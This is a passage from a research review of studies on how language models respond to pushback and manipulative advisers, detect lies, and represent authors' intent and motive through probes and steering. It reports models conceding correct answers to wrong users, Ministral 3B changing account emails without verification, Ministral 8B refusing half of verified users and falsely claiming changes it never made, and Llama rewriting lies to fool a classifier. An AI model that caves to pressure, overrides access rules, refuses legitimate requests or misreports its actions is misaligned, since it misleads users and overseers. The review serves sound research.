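A model could still do well by ignoring everything about the user and working through the question again with the proposed answer in mind. If it then accepted 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, its d′ would be 1.68, about the same as the GPT-6 models'. Checking a proposed answer is often easier than finding one, which may be why simply asking for a second look led to fewer corrections.

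A model could also score well without rechecking anything, by deferring to the user whenever it is unsure. Models are usually less sure of the answers they get wrong, and the user was right on those questions. Basta and colleagues caution that d′ isn't direct evidence that a model recognises a valid correction, and that the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

The cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that knew the literature could have used the citations to tell when the user was right. Citations made four models worse at this, so those models evidently made little use of the clue. Even a model that recognised a fake source would not know whether the user was lying or had picked up the reference somewhere else.

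Basta and colleagues also tested an instruction to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived re-examination. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut the rate at which Llama conceded to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate for right users from 99% to 38%. The instruction mostly made models less likely to concede overall, and d′ improved only for Llama among the three models tested.

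In a second study, the models worked as customer-support agents. A user asked them to change an account's email address, which they were allowed to do only if a message from the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never made the change without that confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke it but refused half of the verified users, and it told a fifth of them that it had made a change when it hadn't.

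Llama had given up nearly all of its correct answers under pressure, but its record here was perfect, probably because the rule gave it something definite to check. An agent can follow such a rule without working out whether the user is honest.

### Advisers with hidden goals

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models with an adviser that sometimes deliberately tried to mislead them. The models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, choose the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser, GPT-5, had the right answer and secret instructions either to help the model or to steer it away from that answer. The models were told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

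On their own, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. Good advice raised this by 20 percentage points and malicious advice lowered it by 41. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on website tasks but only 10 on code tasks. The figures for individual models are rough because the test had only 24 tasks, four of them involving websites.

When asked to rate the advised actions from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the models gave helpful ones an average of 0.54 and harmful ones −0.47. They could often recognise bad advice but followed it anyway, which Robinson and colleagues attribute to naive trust. Warning the models that the adviser might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points.

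A program the researchers built around the models recovered 36. It separately prompts the model to identify the action the adviser wants, rate that action, and choose its own action without advice. It then updates λ, an estimate of the adviser's helpfulness that starts at 0.5, and follows the advice over the model's own choice only if λ exceeds the model's estimated success rate on the task.

In practice, the program mostly ignores advice rather than judging the adviser. After one suggestion with a positive rating v, the researchers' equations give λ = 0.5 + v²/4. The average rating for good advice, 0.54, raises λ only to 0.57. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, v would have to be above 0.89 before the program followed the adviser. The shopping and code tasks involve just one decision, so the adviser can't earn more trust. The results are consistent with this interpretation. With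 the program, models scored about 4 points below their unadvised level when the adviser was malicious and about 3 points above it when the adviser was helpful.

A model can also rate the action without forming a view about the adviser's motives. For example, it might reject a scam listing only because the price is implausible. To test whether the model judges the adviser dishonest, an experimenter could have the same adviser make a second suggestion that the model can't check, and see whether the model trusts it less than the same suggestion from a stranger.

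## Tests of whether models can tell lies from truthful statements by other people

In most tests of lie detection, the model has only a person's words to judge by, whereas an adviser with a hidden goal may reveal it by recommending something harmful. The model is given a hotel review, a personal story or an opinion about a friend, and has to classify it as sincere or made up.

A model can fail to tell lies from truthful statements for three reasons. The text may carry little evidence about the author's honesty, as with the perfect liar among the reviewers. The model may miss evidence that is there. Or it may have a poor prior, for example by assuming honesty so strongly that it answers "truthful" almost every time. A low accuracy score alone doesn't show which reason applies.

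### An apparent ceiling on accuracy

In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to automatically tell lies from truthful statements and pooled the results of 3,653 models on 97 datasets. The models ranged from simple word counters to large language models. After adjustment to equal numbers of truths and lies, so that guessing would give 50%, their average accuracy was 74.4%. When people score statements by hand for signs of truthfulness, accuracy reaches about 70%. Loconte and colleagues therefore suggest that accuracy has a ceiling of 70 to 75%, which they think current research practices are unlikely to raise.

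An accuracy of 74.4% is much better than the 54% that people achieve unaided, but a model this accurate would still label many truthful statements as lies. If it makes errors equally often on truths and lies, its "lie" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.744/0.256, or about 2.9. Where one statement in five is a lie, that verdict raises the probability of a lie from 0.20 to only 0.42. The models also made poor use of uneven base rates. When 90% of a dataset belonged to one class, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% they would score by always giving the more common answer.

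Loconte and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could check, such as descriptions of a video. In another 38%, experimenters told people to lie or be truthful but couldn't verify the resulting statements, and people often build lies out of real memories. In a further 26%, researchers inferred the labels, sometimes from the impressions of human judges, who are bad at telling lies from truth. More complex models did little better than simple ones. Language models fine-tuned for the task scored 3.5 percentage points higher than simple statistical classifiers, while large language models, which researchers mostly prompted without fine-tuning, scored 1.2 points lower. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so these figures don't cover current models.

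"Ceiling" is also a strong word for an average over very different datasets. Some of the high scores probably have little to do with honesty. A quarter of the reports used the collection that includes the Chicago hotel reviews, whose genuine and fake halves came from different websites, so a program can do well by telling the two groups of writers apart. When researchers tested models on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, accuracy fell by 4.7 points on average, and in some earlier studies it fell to chance.

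*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* removed some of these shortcuts. Participants argued for a claim the researchers assigned them and reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the claim, whether or not the claim was true. Trained classifiers and prompted language models both performed near chance. The prompted models' best F1 scores were 0.53 to 0.57, compared with about 0.50 for guessing, apart from one higher score that came from calling every text deceptive. Since even the trained classifiers failed, the arguments probably contained little evidence of their writers' beliefs.

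### Leaning towards "truthful" or "deceptive"

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), early chatbots judged 67 to 99% of messages to be true, compared with 59 to 64% for people. The models still leaned heavily towards "true" when the researchers told them the real share of lies, so a wrong assumption about that share can't fully explain the bias.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements. These were hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each prompt summarised one of seven psychological theories of deception. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, lower than the 59.4% that always answering "truthful" would have scored, since 416 of the statements were true.

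| Theory in the prompt | Answered "truthful" | Correct on truths | Correct on lies | Overall accuracy | Average of truths and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 88% | 89% | 13% | 57.9% | 51% |
| Details and complications | 47% | 55% | 65% | 58.8% | 60% |
| Verifiability approach | 32% | 39% | 78% | 55.2% | 59% |
| (Always "truthful") | 100% | 100% | 0% | 59.4% | 50% |

The last column gives truths and lies equal weight, so chance is 50%. With truth-default theory, the models hardly distinguished truths from lies, and their overall accuracy was close to that of the best alternative only because most of the statements were true. They distinguished truths from lies somewhat better with the other two theories. One holds that honest accounts contain more detail, and the other that they contain more details someone could check. Giving the models passages from the research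 behind each theory made no difference to accuracy.

The results for individual datasets help separate the causes of failure. Half of the hotel reviews were fake. Without the extra passages, the models scored 51.6% on these reviews with truth-default theory and 70.6% when told to look for details and complications. The reviews therefore contained evidence that the models could use when told what to look for. Half of the opinions about friends were also false, but the models scored only 51.7% on them with the same advice. Either these opinions contain little evidence or the advice didn't help the models find it.

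In the cheating interviews, the models often had the opposite bias, and they seem to treat an interrogation as a sign of guilt. When given the theory that liars leak their emotions, they believed only 25% of the denials in one set of interviews and were right 33% of the time, whereas always answering "truthful" would have scored 84%. Markowitz and Levine had found a similar contrast in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), where Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to believe people's opinions about friends and disbelieve people questioned about cheating.

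Reasoning changes models' bias towards judging statements truthful or deceptive more reliably than it improves their detection of lies. According to *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), reasoning models were less inclined than other models to call statements true, but more inclined than people. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asking small models to reason step by step made them lean towards "deceptive", while larger models still leaned towards "truthful".

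### Rewriting statements to fool a classifier

People might know more about how lies sound than how poorly they detect them suggests. To test this, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues had people and Llama 3.3 rewrite personal stories to fool a classifier trained on true and invented stories (*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, 2026). The classifier judged 78% of new stories correctly, compared with the 52% it would have scored by always answering "deceptive".

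Participants had to make a true story sound invented or an invented one sound true, while keeping its meaning and approximate length. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's prediction and confidence after each one. Llama received the same instructions and feedback. The classifier had originally classified every story correctly with at least 80% confidence.

| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
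|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as the truth | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make the truth pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Paraphrasing alone accounted for part of Llama's success with lies. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as true after one attempt. When they told it to fool the classifier, the figure was 53.8%. Almost no true stories passed as lies after one attempt under either instruction.

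The changes in wording suggest why. According to one theory, memories of real events contain more sensory detail and fewer words about thinking than invented ones. On a measure of this difference, people raised a story's score by 0.8 points when making a lie sound true and lowered it by 3.0 when making the truth sound like a lie. Llama raised it in both cases, by 2.3 and 2.6 points. Llama seems to have only a way of writing that sounds truthful, while people seem to have a working idea of deception that they can use to make a story sound true or false, even though they often name the wrong cues when asked.

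Pfründer and colleagues conclude that Llama lacks a representation of deceptive cues, perhaps because its post-training rewarded honest and helpful answers. The evidence doesn't establish this, because Llama may represent those cues but be unable to write in a deceptive style, much as other models held information about reviews that their answers didn't reflect. Running the same test on a base model would help show whether post-training is responsible. The researchers also used only one classifier, so people may have exploited its particular weaknesses. The classifier had learned to recognise invented stories, which isn't quite the same as recognising an intention to mislead.

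### Lies in games

Games are a source of lies that people tell for their own reasons. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, players negotiate in private and then all move at once. In one collection of 12 games, players marked 842 of their own 17,289 messages as lies, or about 5%, so a program that labeled every message truthful would be right about 95% of the time.

In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 of these messages, 80 of them lies, to Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave it the board position and the moves that Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, predicted the sender would make. Llama caught 55% of the lies but also flagged 412 of the 920 honest messages. It was about 1.2 times as likely to flag a lie as an honest message, roughly the same likelihood ratio as for an ordinary human judge. Only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies,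 compared with 8% if it had flagged at random.

The researchers then built a classifier that also considers what the players stand to gain. Suppose player j asks player i to make the move âᵢ and promises to play âⱼ in return, and that aᵢ and aⱼ are the moves they would otherwise make. Cicero's estimate u of a player's future success gives three measures:

Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

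Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Bait is what i gains by accepting if j keeps the promise, switch is what i loses if j breaks the promise, and edge is what j gains from i's cooperation while breaking it. The classifier combined these numbers with the text of the message. It caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm. Its accuracy was 93.8%, barely above the 92% from treating every message as truthful, but its accusations were far more informative than Llama's.

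For some lies, the game therefore offered evidence that Llama missed or couldn't work out. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier was trained on labelled messages and Llama was not. But an older network that was also trained on labelled messages, and used the conversation and the players' relative power, caught only 17% of the lies, and about a quarter of its accusations were correct. This suggests that information about the players' incentives helped the new classifier. Of the 61 lies that the new classifier missed, 41 contained no proposed moves that it could evaluate.

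Some of the missed evidence may be in the conversation itself. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested early versions of GPT on 915 messages from one Diplomacy game. GPT-4's F1 score for finding lies was about 0.22, compared with 0.09 for guessing and 0.25 for the people who had received the messages. The score rose to about 0.30 when GPT-4 instead criticised and revised GPT-3's predictions, without seeing the correct answers.

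In Mafia, another name for Werewolf, the task is to identify the players who secretly belong to the mafia rather than to judge whether a single message is true. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of 28 games between people and name the two mafia players. It named at least one correctly in 58.6% of its attempts and both in 12.6%, compared with 40.3% and 2.6% for guessing. It named at least one correctly in 46% of attempts after the first day of play and 74% after the third.

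Something other than better judgement of what people said could explain that rise. The mafia kill someone each night, and a reader can rule out the victims. In a ten-player game, ruling out two victims raises the chance of guessing at least one mafia player from 38% to 46%. Votes also give clues. The games that lasted three days may also have been easier to judge than those that ended sooner.

### Separating the causes of failure

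To check whether a model mislabels statements only because it misjudges how common lies are, a researcher can ask it how likely each statement is to be a lie, then measure how often a randomly chosen lie gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing would give 50%. A model that is only too trusting will give both low probabilities but tend to rank the lie higher. If a model does no better than chance, the researcher can train a classifier on similar statements and test it on new ones. If the classifier succeeds, the text of the lies differs from that of the truths, though the difference may come from how the researchers collected the statements. Failure is weaker evidence that the text doesn't differ, because a better classifier might succeed.

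Giving a model earlier statements by the same person tests whether a single statement contained too little evidence. Suppose someone is either consistently honest or consistently deceptive, with a prior probability of 0.2 of being deceptive, and each of their statements is independent evidence of deception with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. One statement barely changes the probability, but ten raise it to 0.61. The model should improve as statements accumulate if it can use such weak evidence, but not otherwise. The experiment needs a control in which the model sees the same number of statements by other people. If those help just as much, the model has probably learned about the topic or the task rather than this author.

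This works best for people whose honesty is fairly stable. A Diplomacy player may tell an ally the truth for several turns so that the ally will believe one decisive lie. A model that predicts the player will stay honest would then become more confident in its wrong prediction with each earlier message it read.

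## Probing and steering studies of how models represent intent and motive

A model can hold information about an author in its activations and still answer questions about that author badly, as Laubrock found with the hotel reviews. Researchers have therefore searched models' activations for representations of what an author feels, wants or intends.

### The sentiment neuron

An early success was the sentiment neuron, a unit in a network trained on Amazon reviews, which Andreas cites as evidence that models infer attitudes. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found that a classifier using only this unit labelled 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for one using all 4,096 units. The network stored nearly all its information about sentiment in this unit's value, which it updated as it processed the review.

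The researchers suggested that the model learned to represent sentiment because sentiment helps predict wording, but they called the reason "an open question". They also thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on novels to represent the exact sentiment of a product review. If they are right, a model learns to represent an author's attitude only when doing so helps it predict its training text.

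Recognising sentiment also takes little more than detecting words. A simple classifier trained on labelled reviews scored 91.9% on the same film reviews using only short word sequences. The unit could therefore be keeping a running count of pleasant and unpleasant phrases.

### What the sender of a message wants

People sometimes share something they made because they want someone to admire it, and a chatbot replies with suggestions for improvement. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether models that do this fail to recognise what the sender wants. Unlike most studies of this kind, this one concerns the goal of the text's author, not of someone the text describes.

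Kwon wrote two messages about each of 60 objects, such as a birdhouse. Both messages ended in the same words, but the sender expressed pride in the object at the start of one and asked for blunt criticism at the start of the other. Kwon trained a probe to distinguish the two openings using the model's activations just before its reply. Each kind of opening had eight wordings, and Kwon tested the probe only on wordings left out of its training. A classifier that used only word counts scored 48% on the same test, about the same as guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. Accuracy also reached 100% in five other post-trained models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

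The probe might only have detected that some senders were asking for something. Kwon therefore rewrote the messages so that every sender made a request, either to celebrate the object or to criticise it. The probe's best score was still 96 to 100% in the four models tested, compared with 69% for word counts.

In a harder version, the sender never said what they wanted. The object was either a birthday present for the sender's mother, suggesting a wish for appreciation, or a piece for a portfolio, suggesting a wish for scrutiny. The probe scored 87 to 95%, compared with 65% for word counts. A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probe might have been detecting warmth. To test this, Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. It scored 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama 3.1 8B, so in Llama much of what the probe had learned didn't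 carry over to neutral messages.

All six models represented what the sender wanted, but three of them still offered unrequested feedback in 35 to 43% of their replies when the sender wanted recognition. Kwon then steered each model by adding a direction based on the probe's weights.

| Model | Respected the wish for recognition | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
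| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

An explicit instruction worked about as well as steering in Qwen2.5-3B, raising the figure to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

The wish was decodable several layers before steering could change the reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe decoded the wish perfectly at layer 24, but steering there raised the figure only from 65% to 67%, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. Kwon cautions that such a delay is common, even for features that models act on, so it doesn't prove that the model recognised the wish and then discarded it.

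The steering results are less clear than the table suggests. Kwon steered each model both ways along the direction, counted how many of 24 replies contained feedback each way, and did the same with 48 random directions of the same size. The two counts differed by 14 replies in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, but the most effective random directions produced differences of 13 and 15. When senders had asked for criticism, steering towards recognition also reduced the share of replies containing feedback, from 68% to 42% in Llama and from about 80% to about 10% in the two smaller Qwen models.

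The direction may therefore partly control whether the model gives feedback at all. Kwon replies that a direction fitted to feedback itself was almost perpendicular to the one used for steering. A more direct check would be to ask the steered model what the sender wanted. If the direction represents the sender's wish, its answer should change along with its reply.

Kwon also tested another pair of wishes, in which someone describing a difficulty wanted either support or practical help but again only implied which. The probe scored 71 to 86%, compared with 57% for word counts, but steering had no more effect than steering in random directions. The results for this pair are evidence that the models represent the sender's wish, but not that the representation affects their replies.

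### The same probe in base models

The most important result for prediction pressure is that the probe scored 99% when Kwon ran it on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Base models aren't trained on raters' feedback, so that feedback can't explain the result, though it could in a chatbot. In ordinary text, someone who asks for criticism is more likely to receive it, so representing the wish for criticism would help a base model predict the response.

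Kwon sees this as support for Andreas's conjecture that a predictor comes to represent the agent behind a text. It does support the conjecture for wishes that the author states, but a model can group eight ways of asking for criticism by understanding the sentences, without inferring anything hidden. Kwon reports no base-model results for the implied wishes. The training text of recent base models can also include chatbot conversations, so testing a base model may not fully exclude the effects of assistant training. The experiment also included only senders who wanted the reader to understand them, and none with a deceptive goal.

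### A whistleblower's motives

People state their motives less often than their wishes, so readers usually have to guess motives from actions. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared people's guesses about a whistleblower's motives with those of five models. In the story, a doctor bills a health insurer for treatment that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper.

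The models ranked Bauer's moral character in these four cases much as people did, but they rated his motives more favorably. On a six-point scale, they rated his concern for others 1.1 points higher than people did and his sense of duty 0.7 points higher. They rated his self-interest 0.9 points lower and his wish to harm his colleague 1.1 points lower.

These ratings could mean that the models don't represent malice in Bauer, or that they represent it but don't report it, perhaps because post-training taught them not to speak ill of people. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to determine which explanation was right for the post-trained version of Gemma 4 12B. They described 70 everyday events in four versions each, which differed only in the sentence that gave the person's reason for acting (duty, concern for others, self-interest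 or a wish to harm). For each motive, they trained a probe to distinguish the texts that stated it from the others.

The model then read the whistleblower story and rated statements such as "Dr Bauer wanted to help others". Just before each answer, Wu and Shi recorded the probe's output (the internal reading) and the average rating implied by the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 6 (the expressed reading). They put both on the same scale:

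reading = (value for Bauer − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive)

The averages come from the 70 events. Duty and a wish to harm count as opposites, as do concern for others and self-interest. Suppose the model gives an average duty rating of 5.5 to people who acted from duty and 3 to people who wanted to do harm. A rating of 5 for Bauer then becomes (5 − 3)/(5.5 − 3) = 0.8. A reading of 1 means the model rates the motive as strongly for Bauer as it does, on average, for people in texts that state it outright. Readings can fall below 0 or above 1.

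| Motive | Internal, report to clinic | Expressed, report to clinic | Internal, report to authorities | Expressed, report to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and the wish to harm, the internal and expressed readings are both low and don't differ significantly. Wu and Shi conclude that the model isn't hiding malice, because it represents little to begin with. For duty and concern for others, the expressed readings are much higher than the internal ones, so the model expresses more virtue than it appears to represent. Wu and Shi preregistered the test, and repeating it with new simulated respondents gave almost the same numbers.

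The conclusion about malice depends on the probe being able to detect it. When the story stated that Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When the story only gave him a grudge, the internal reading rose by 0.24 and the expressed reading by 0.20. The probe therefore seems to respond to implied motives as well as stated ones.

The probe for self-interest did worse on the same kind of test. When the story made the two doctors rivals for a job, the expressed reading of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. The model evidently detected a motive that the probe missed, so a low internal reading is weak evidence that the model represents little self-interest. A sentence about Bauer's patients raised the expressed reading of concern for others by 0.27 and the internal one by 0.13. This suggests that the probe for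 concern is also insensitive, which would explain part of the apparent exaggeration.

Another difficulty is that the measurement was taken when the model was about to give a rating, so the probe readings may partly reflect the upcoming number. They can't reflect only that, or the two readings would have matched for every motive. But the match for malice is less informative than a match from an earlier reading, taken while the model was still processing the story.

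### Volunteering malice

Rating scales suggest motives to the model, so Wu and Shi also let it explain an action in its own words. They used an earlier study in which 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that his colleagues have misled customers, and wrote down why he acted as he did. Gemma completed a sentence about what Stephan wanted, 100 times for each of the four actions he might take. Another language model then sorted all the answers by motive without being told who had written them.

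| Version of the story | Answers that named a wish to harm or embarrass |
|---|---|
| Original, people | 8.5–16.3% |
| Original, Gemma | 0–1% |
| With an added grudge, Gemma | 55–93% |
| With an added sentence about moving an armchair, Gemma | 0–7% |

The sentences about the armchair and the grudge were about the same length, so length doesn't explain the change. Gemma can infer malice but needs a specific reason to, as would a reader with a very low prior for malice. The experiment can't show that this prior is wrong, because Stephan and Bauer are invented, so nobody can check their motives, and people may be too suspicious.

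### Steering the motives

Wu and Shi also changed the model's ratings by steering. For each motive, they took the average activations on texts that stated it, subtracted the average on texts that stated its opposite, and added or subtracted a multiple of the difference just before the answer. Adding 0.88 times the difference raised the rating for the wish to harm, which had been 0.70 points too low, to the human average. Adding 0.92 times the difference did the same for self-interest. Subtracting only 0.27 times the difference lowered the rating for concern for others to the human average. The duty rating barely moved until they had subtracted about 0.8 times the difference, then fell steeply and reached the human average at 0.90.

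Each change also affected other motives. Steering towards malice raised the ratings for self-interest and, oddly, for concern for others, which were already too high. Steering away from concern for others lowered all the other ratings. This could be partly due to how Wu and Shi derived the directions. They measured the activations just before an answer, when the right answer is a high number if the text states the motive, so adding these directions may partly push the model towards higher numbers on any question. An earlier test suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because a similar direction changed the ratings for malice but left a rating for concern nearly unchanged. No single change reproduced the human ratings for all four motives.

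The study doesn't show what the model learned from prediction. Wu and Shi also ran the base version of Gemma, but its ratings for texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite differed by only about half a point, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 points in the post-trained version. They call the comparison uninformative. The base model's internal readings for malice were no higher than the post-trained version's, which is slight evidence against the idea that post-training removed them.

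These motives also belong to a character, not to an author. A psychologist wrote the whistleblower story to measure people's judgements, and nobody asked the model about that aim. The prompt also told the model to answer as a particular member of the public, such as an 18-year-old woman from Germany, so its ratings may reflect how it expects such a person to judge Bauer. Four Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1, showed a broadly similar pattern of ratings, but Wu and Shi couldn't examine their activations.

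### Models of the user

Other researchers have studied how a chatbot represents its user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama-2-Chat 13B to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes' best accuracy was 94 to 98%. When they used a related set of probes to steer the model toward a different user characteristic, its answers changed to match on 93 to 100% of the test questions, depending on the characteristic. For example, when they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the model's answer included the claim that no direct flights to Hawaii were available.

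Chen and colleagues used conversations written by language models that were instructed to reflect a given characteristic of the user. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) found that a classifier using only word sequences scored 92 to 98%, about the same as the probes. The probe scores therefore don't show whether the model represents its user. The steering results are better evidence, but they show only that the model's answers can depend on such directions, not that it normally estimates these characteristics correctly.

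User characteristics can be much harder to infer from conversations that weren't written to reveal them. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to guess users' characteristics from their conversation history. Gender and English proficiency were the only characteristics on which it beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. For education, its F1 score was 33, compared with 60 for the baseline. A model may represent more about a user than it reports when asked.

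Unlike age and gender, which are stable, an author's goal may become clear only gradually. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) measures what a model infers about its user when the user introduces themselves and again after one, three and six further rounds of conversation, a design that could be adapted to goals. If the likelihood ratio for each round were known, researchers could compare the changes in the model's inferences with those Bayes' rule prescribes. This comparison is possible for artificial authors, but not in any of the studies of intent and motive described here.

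### Keeping speakers apart

A model reading a conversation also has to track which speaker has which attitude. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined this for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had a model write dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited person and a melancholy assistant. They looked for directions that represented each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns.

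The model represented the current speaker's emotion along much the same directions whether that speaker was the human or the assistant, and the other speaker's emotion along a nearly perpendicular set. Replacing the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar results. The representation of a person's emotion therefore moves from one set of directions to the other when the turn changes, so the model doesn't seem to have a fixed place for the user's emotions.

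Sofroniew and colleagues found that a language model's emotion representations mostly concerned the emotion relevant to the next few words, and didn't keep a lasting record of how each person felt. They point out that the model can still attend to earlier positions when needed. If models represent motives the same way, a probe applied at the end of an email might miss a motive that the model had represented only at the suspicious sentence.

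The directions for the current speaker's emotion resembled those the researchers had extracted from stories about fictional people. The model therefore seems to use the same representation for someone who is speaking and someone the text describes, so its separation between speakers does not distinguish an author from a character.

### What other people believe

To recognise a lie, a reader has to distinguish what the speaker believes from what is true. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) probed Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B as they read stories in which a character may have a false belief. The probes could decode both what the character believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe, but were generally better at the latter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), steering the models along the directions found by the probes changed how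 well they answered questions about beliefs, including on tasks the probes weren't trained on.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) questions whether such representations are specifically about minds. It attributes success on a false-belief task to a general ability to detect that two things differ. In the steering experiments, the researchers changed the model's answer about a location, then restored the original signals in the parts of the network that look the location up. This reversed part of the change, so the steering works partly through those parts.

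A general detector of divergence could still be useful for understanding people. But detecting that a statement diverges from the facts isn't enough to judge honesty, because honest mistakes diverge from them too.

### What a probe score can show

All the information that a probe can find about an author was already in the text, because the activations are computed from it. A high score by itself therefore shows little about what the model has worked out. Garg proposes comparing it with a floor, the score that simple features of the text already allow, and a ceiling, the best score that the full text allows:

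share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The first three rows of the table apply this calculation to Kwon's results, with the ceiling set at 100%. Garg calculated the fourth row and, for the fifth, compared the scores directly because the floor was so close to the ceiling.

| Property | Floor from words | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's stated wish for recognition or criticism | 48% | 100% | 100% |
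| Sender's implied wish for appreciation or scrutiny | 65% | 87–95% | 63–86% |
| Sender's implied wish for support or help | 57% | 71–86% | 33–67% |
| Truth of a statement, on a new type of statement | 49% | 97% | 94% |
| User's age, gender, education or status | 92–98% | 94–98% | No clear gain |

The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Kwon's word counter treats "flaws" and "criticism" as unrelated, so it fails on new wordings that a slightly better program might handle. A baseline that used the meaning of individual sentences would be harder to beat, and might leave little room for improvement on the stated wishes.

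The ceiling on a probe's score matters most for authors who hide their goals. For a perfect liar, it falls to the level of guessing, so a failed probe is no evidence that the model can't infer motives. Garg demonstrates the problem with small networks that had to estimate how much a set of scientific studies disagreed. When the data became noisier, one probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before, so its lower score was not evidence that the network's representation had become worse.

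A simple baseline can also score so high that a probe has no room to beat it. In the example with the gushing reviews, a program that counts gushing sentences does as well as the ideal Bayesian reader, so no probe score on those reviews could show that a model had inferred the reviewer's purpose. A useful test needs authors whose goals affect the text in ways that simple cues don't capture.

Researchers also need to check that a probe is detecting information the model already represents, rather than learning the task itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns those nearly as well, its success on the real labels is weaker evidence about the model. Kwon ran a similar check by shuffling the labels, after which no probe in Qwen2.5-3B scored above 61%. *SocioProbe* (2022) looked for writers' age and gender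 in pretrained models, using both ordinary probes and a measure of how compactly a probe can describe the labels. This measure treats a property as less accessible if extracting it takes a complicated probe or many examples.

Topic and style need separate controls. Wu and Shi paired each event with all four motives, so the topic couldn't reveal the motive, and Kwon paired each object with both wishes. The hotel reviews aren't matched this way. When matching isn't possible, researchers can train a probe on one subject and test it on another, as in the fourth row of the table. This removes many accidental cues, but not those that both subjects share.

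### What steering adds

Steering can show that a direction affects the output, but finding the right direction takes some searching. Kwon's steering failed with the difference between average activations but worked with the probe's weights at a later layer. In Wu and Shi's experiments, the difference between averages changed the ratings, while the probe's weights had almost no effect until the steering was so strong that the model could no longer answer with a number. A failed steering experiment may therefore mean only that the researchers used the wrong direction or layer.

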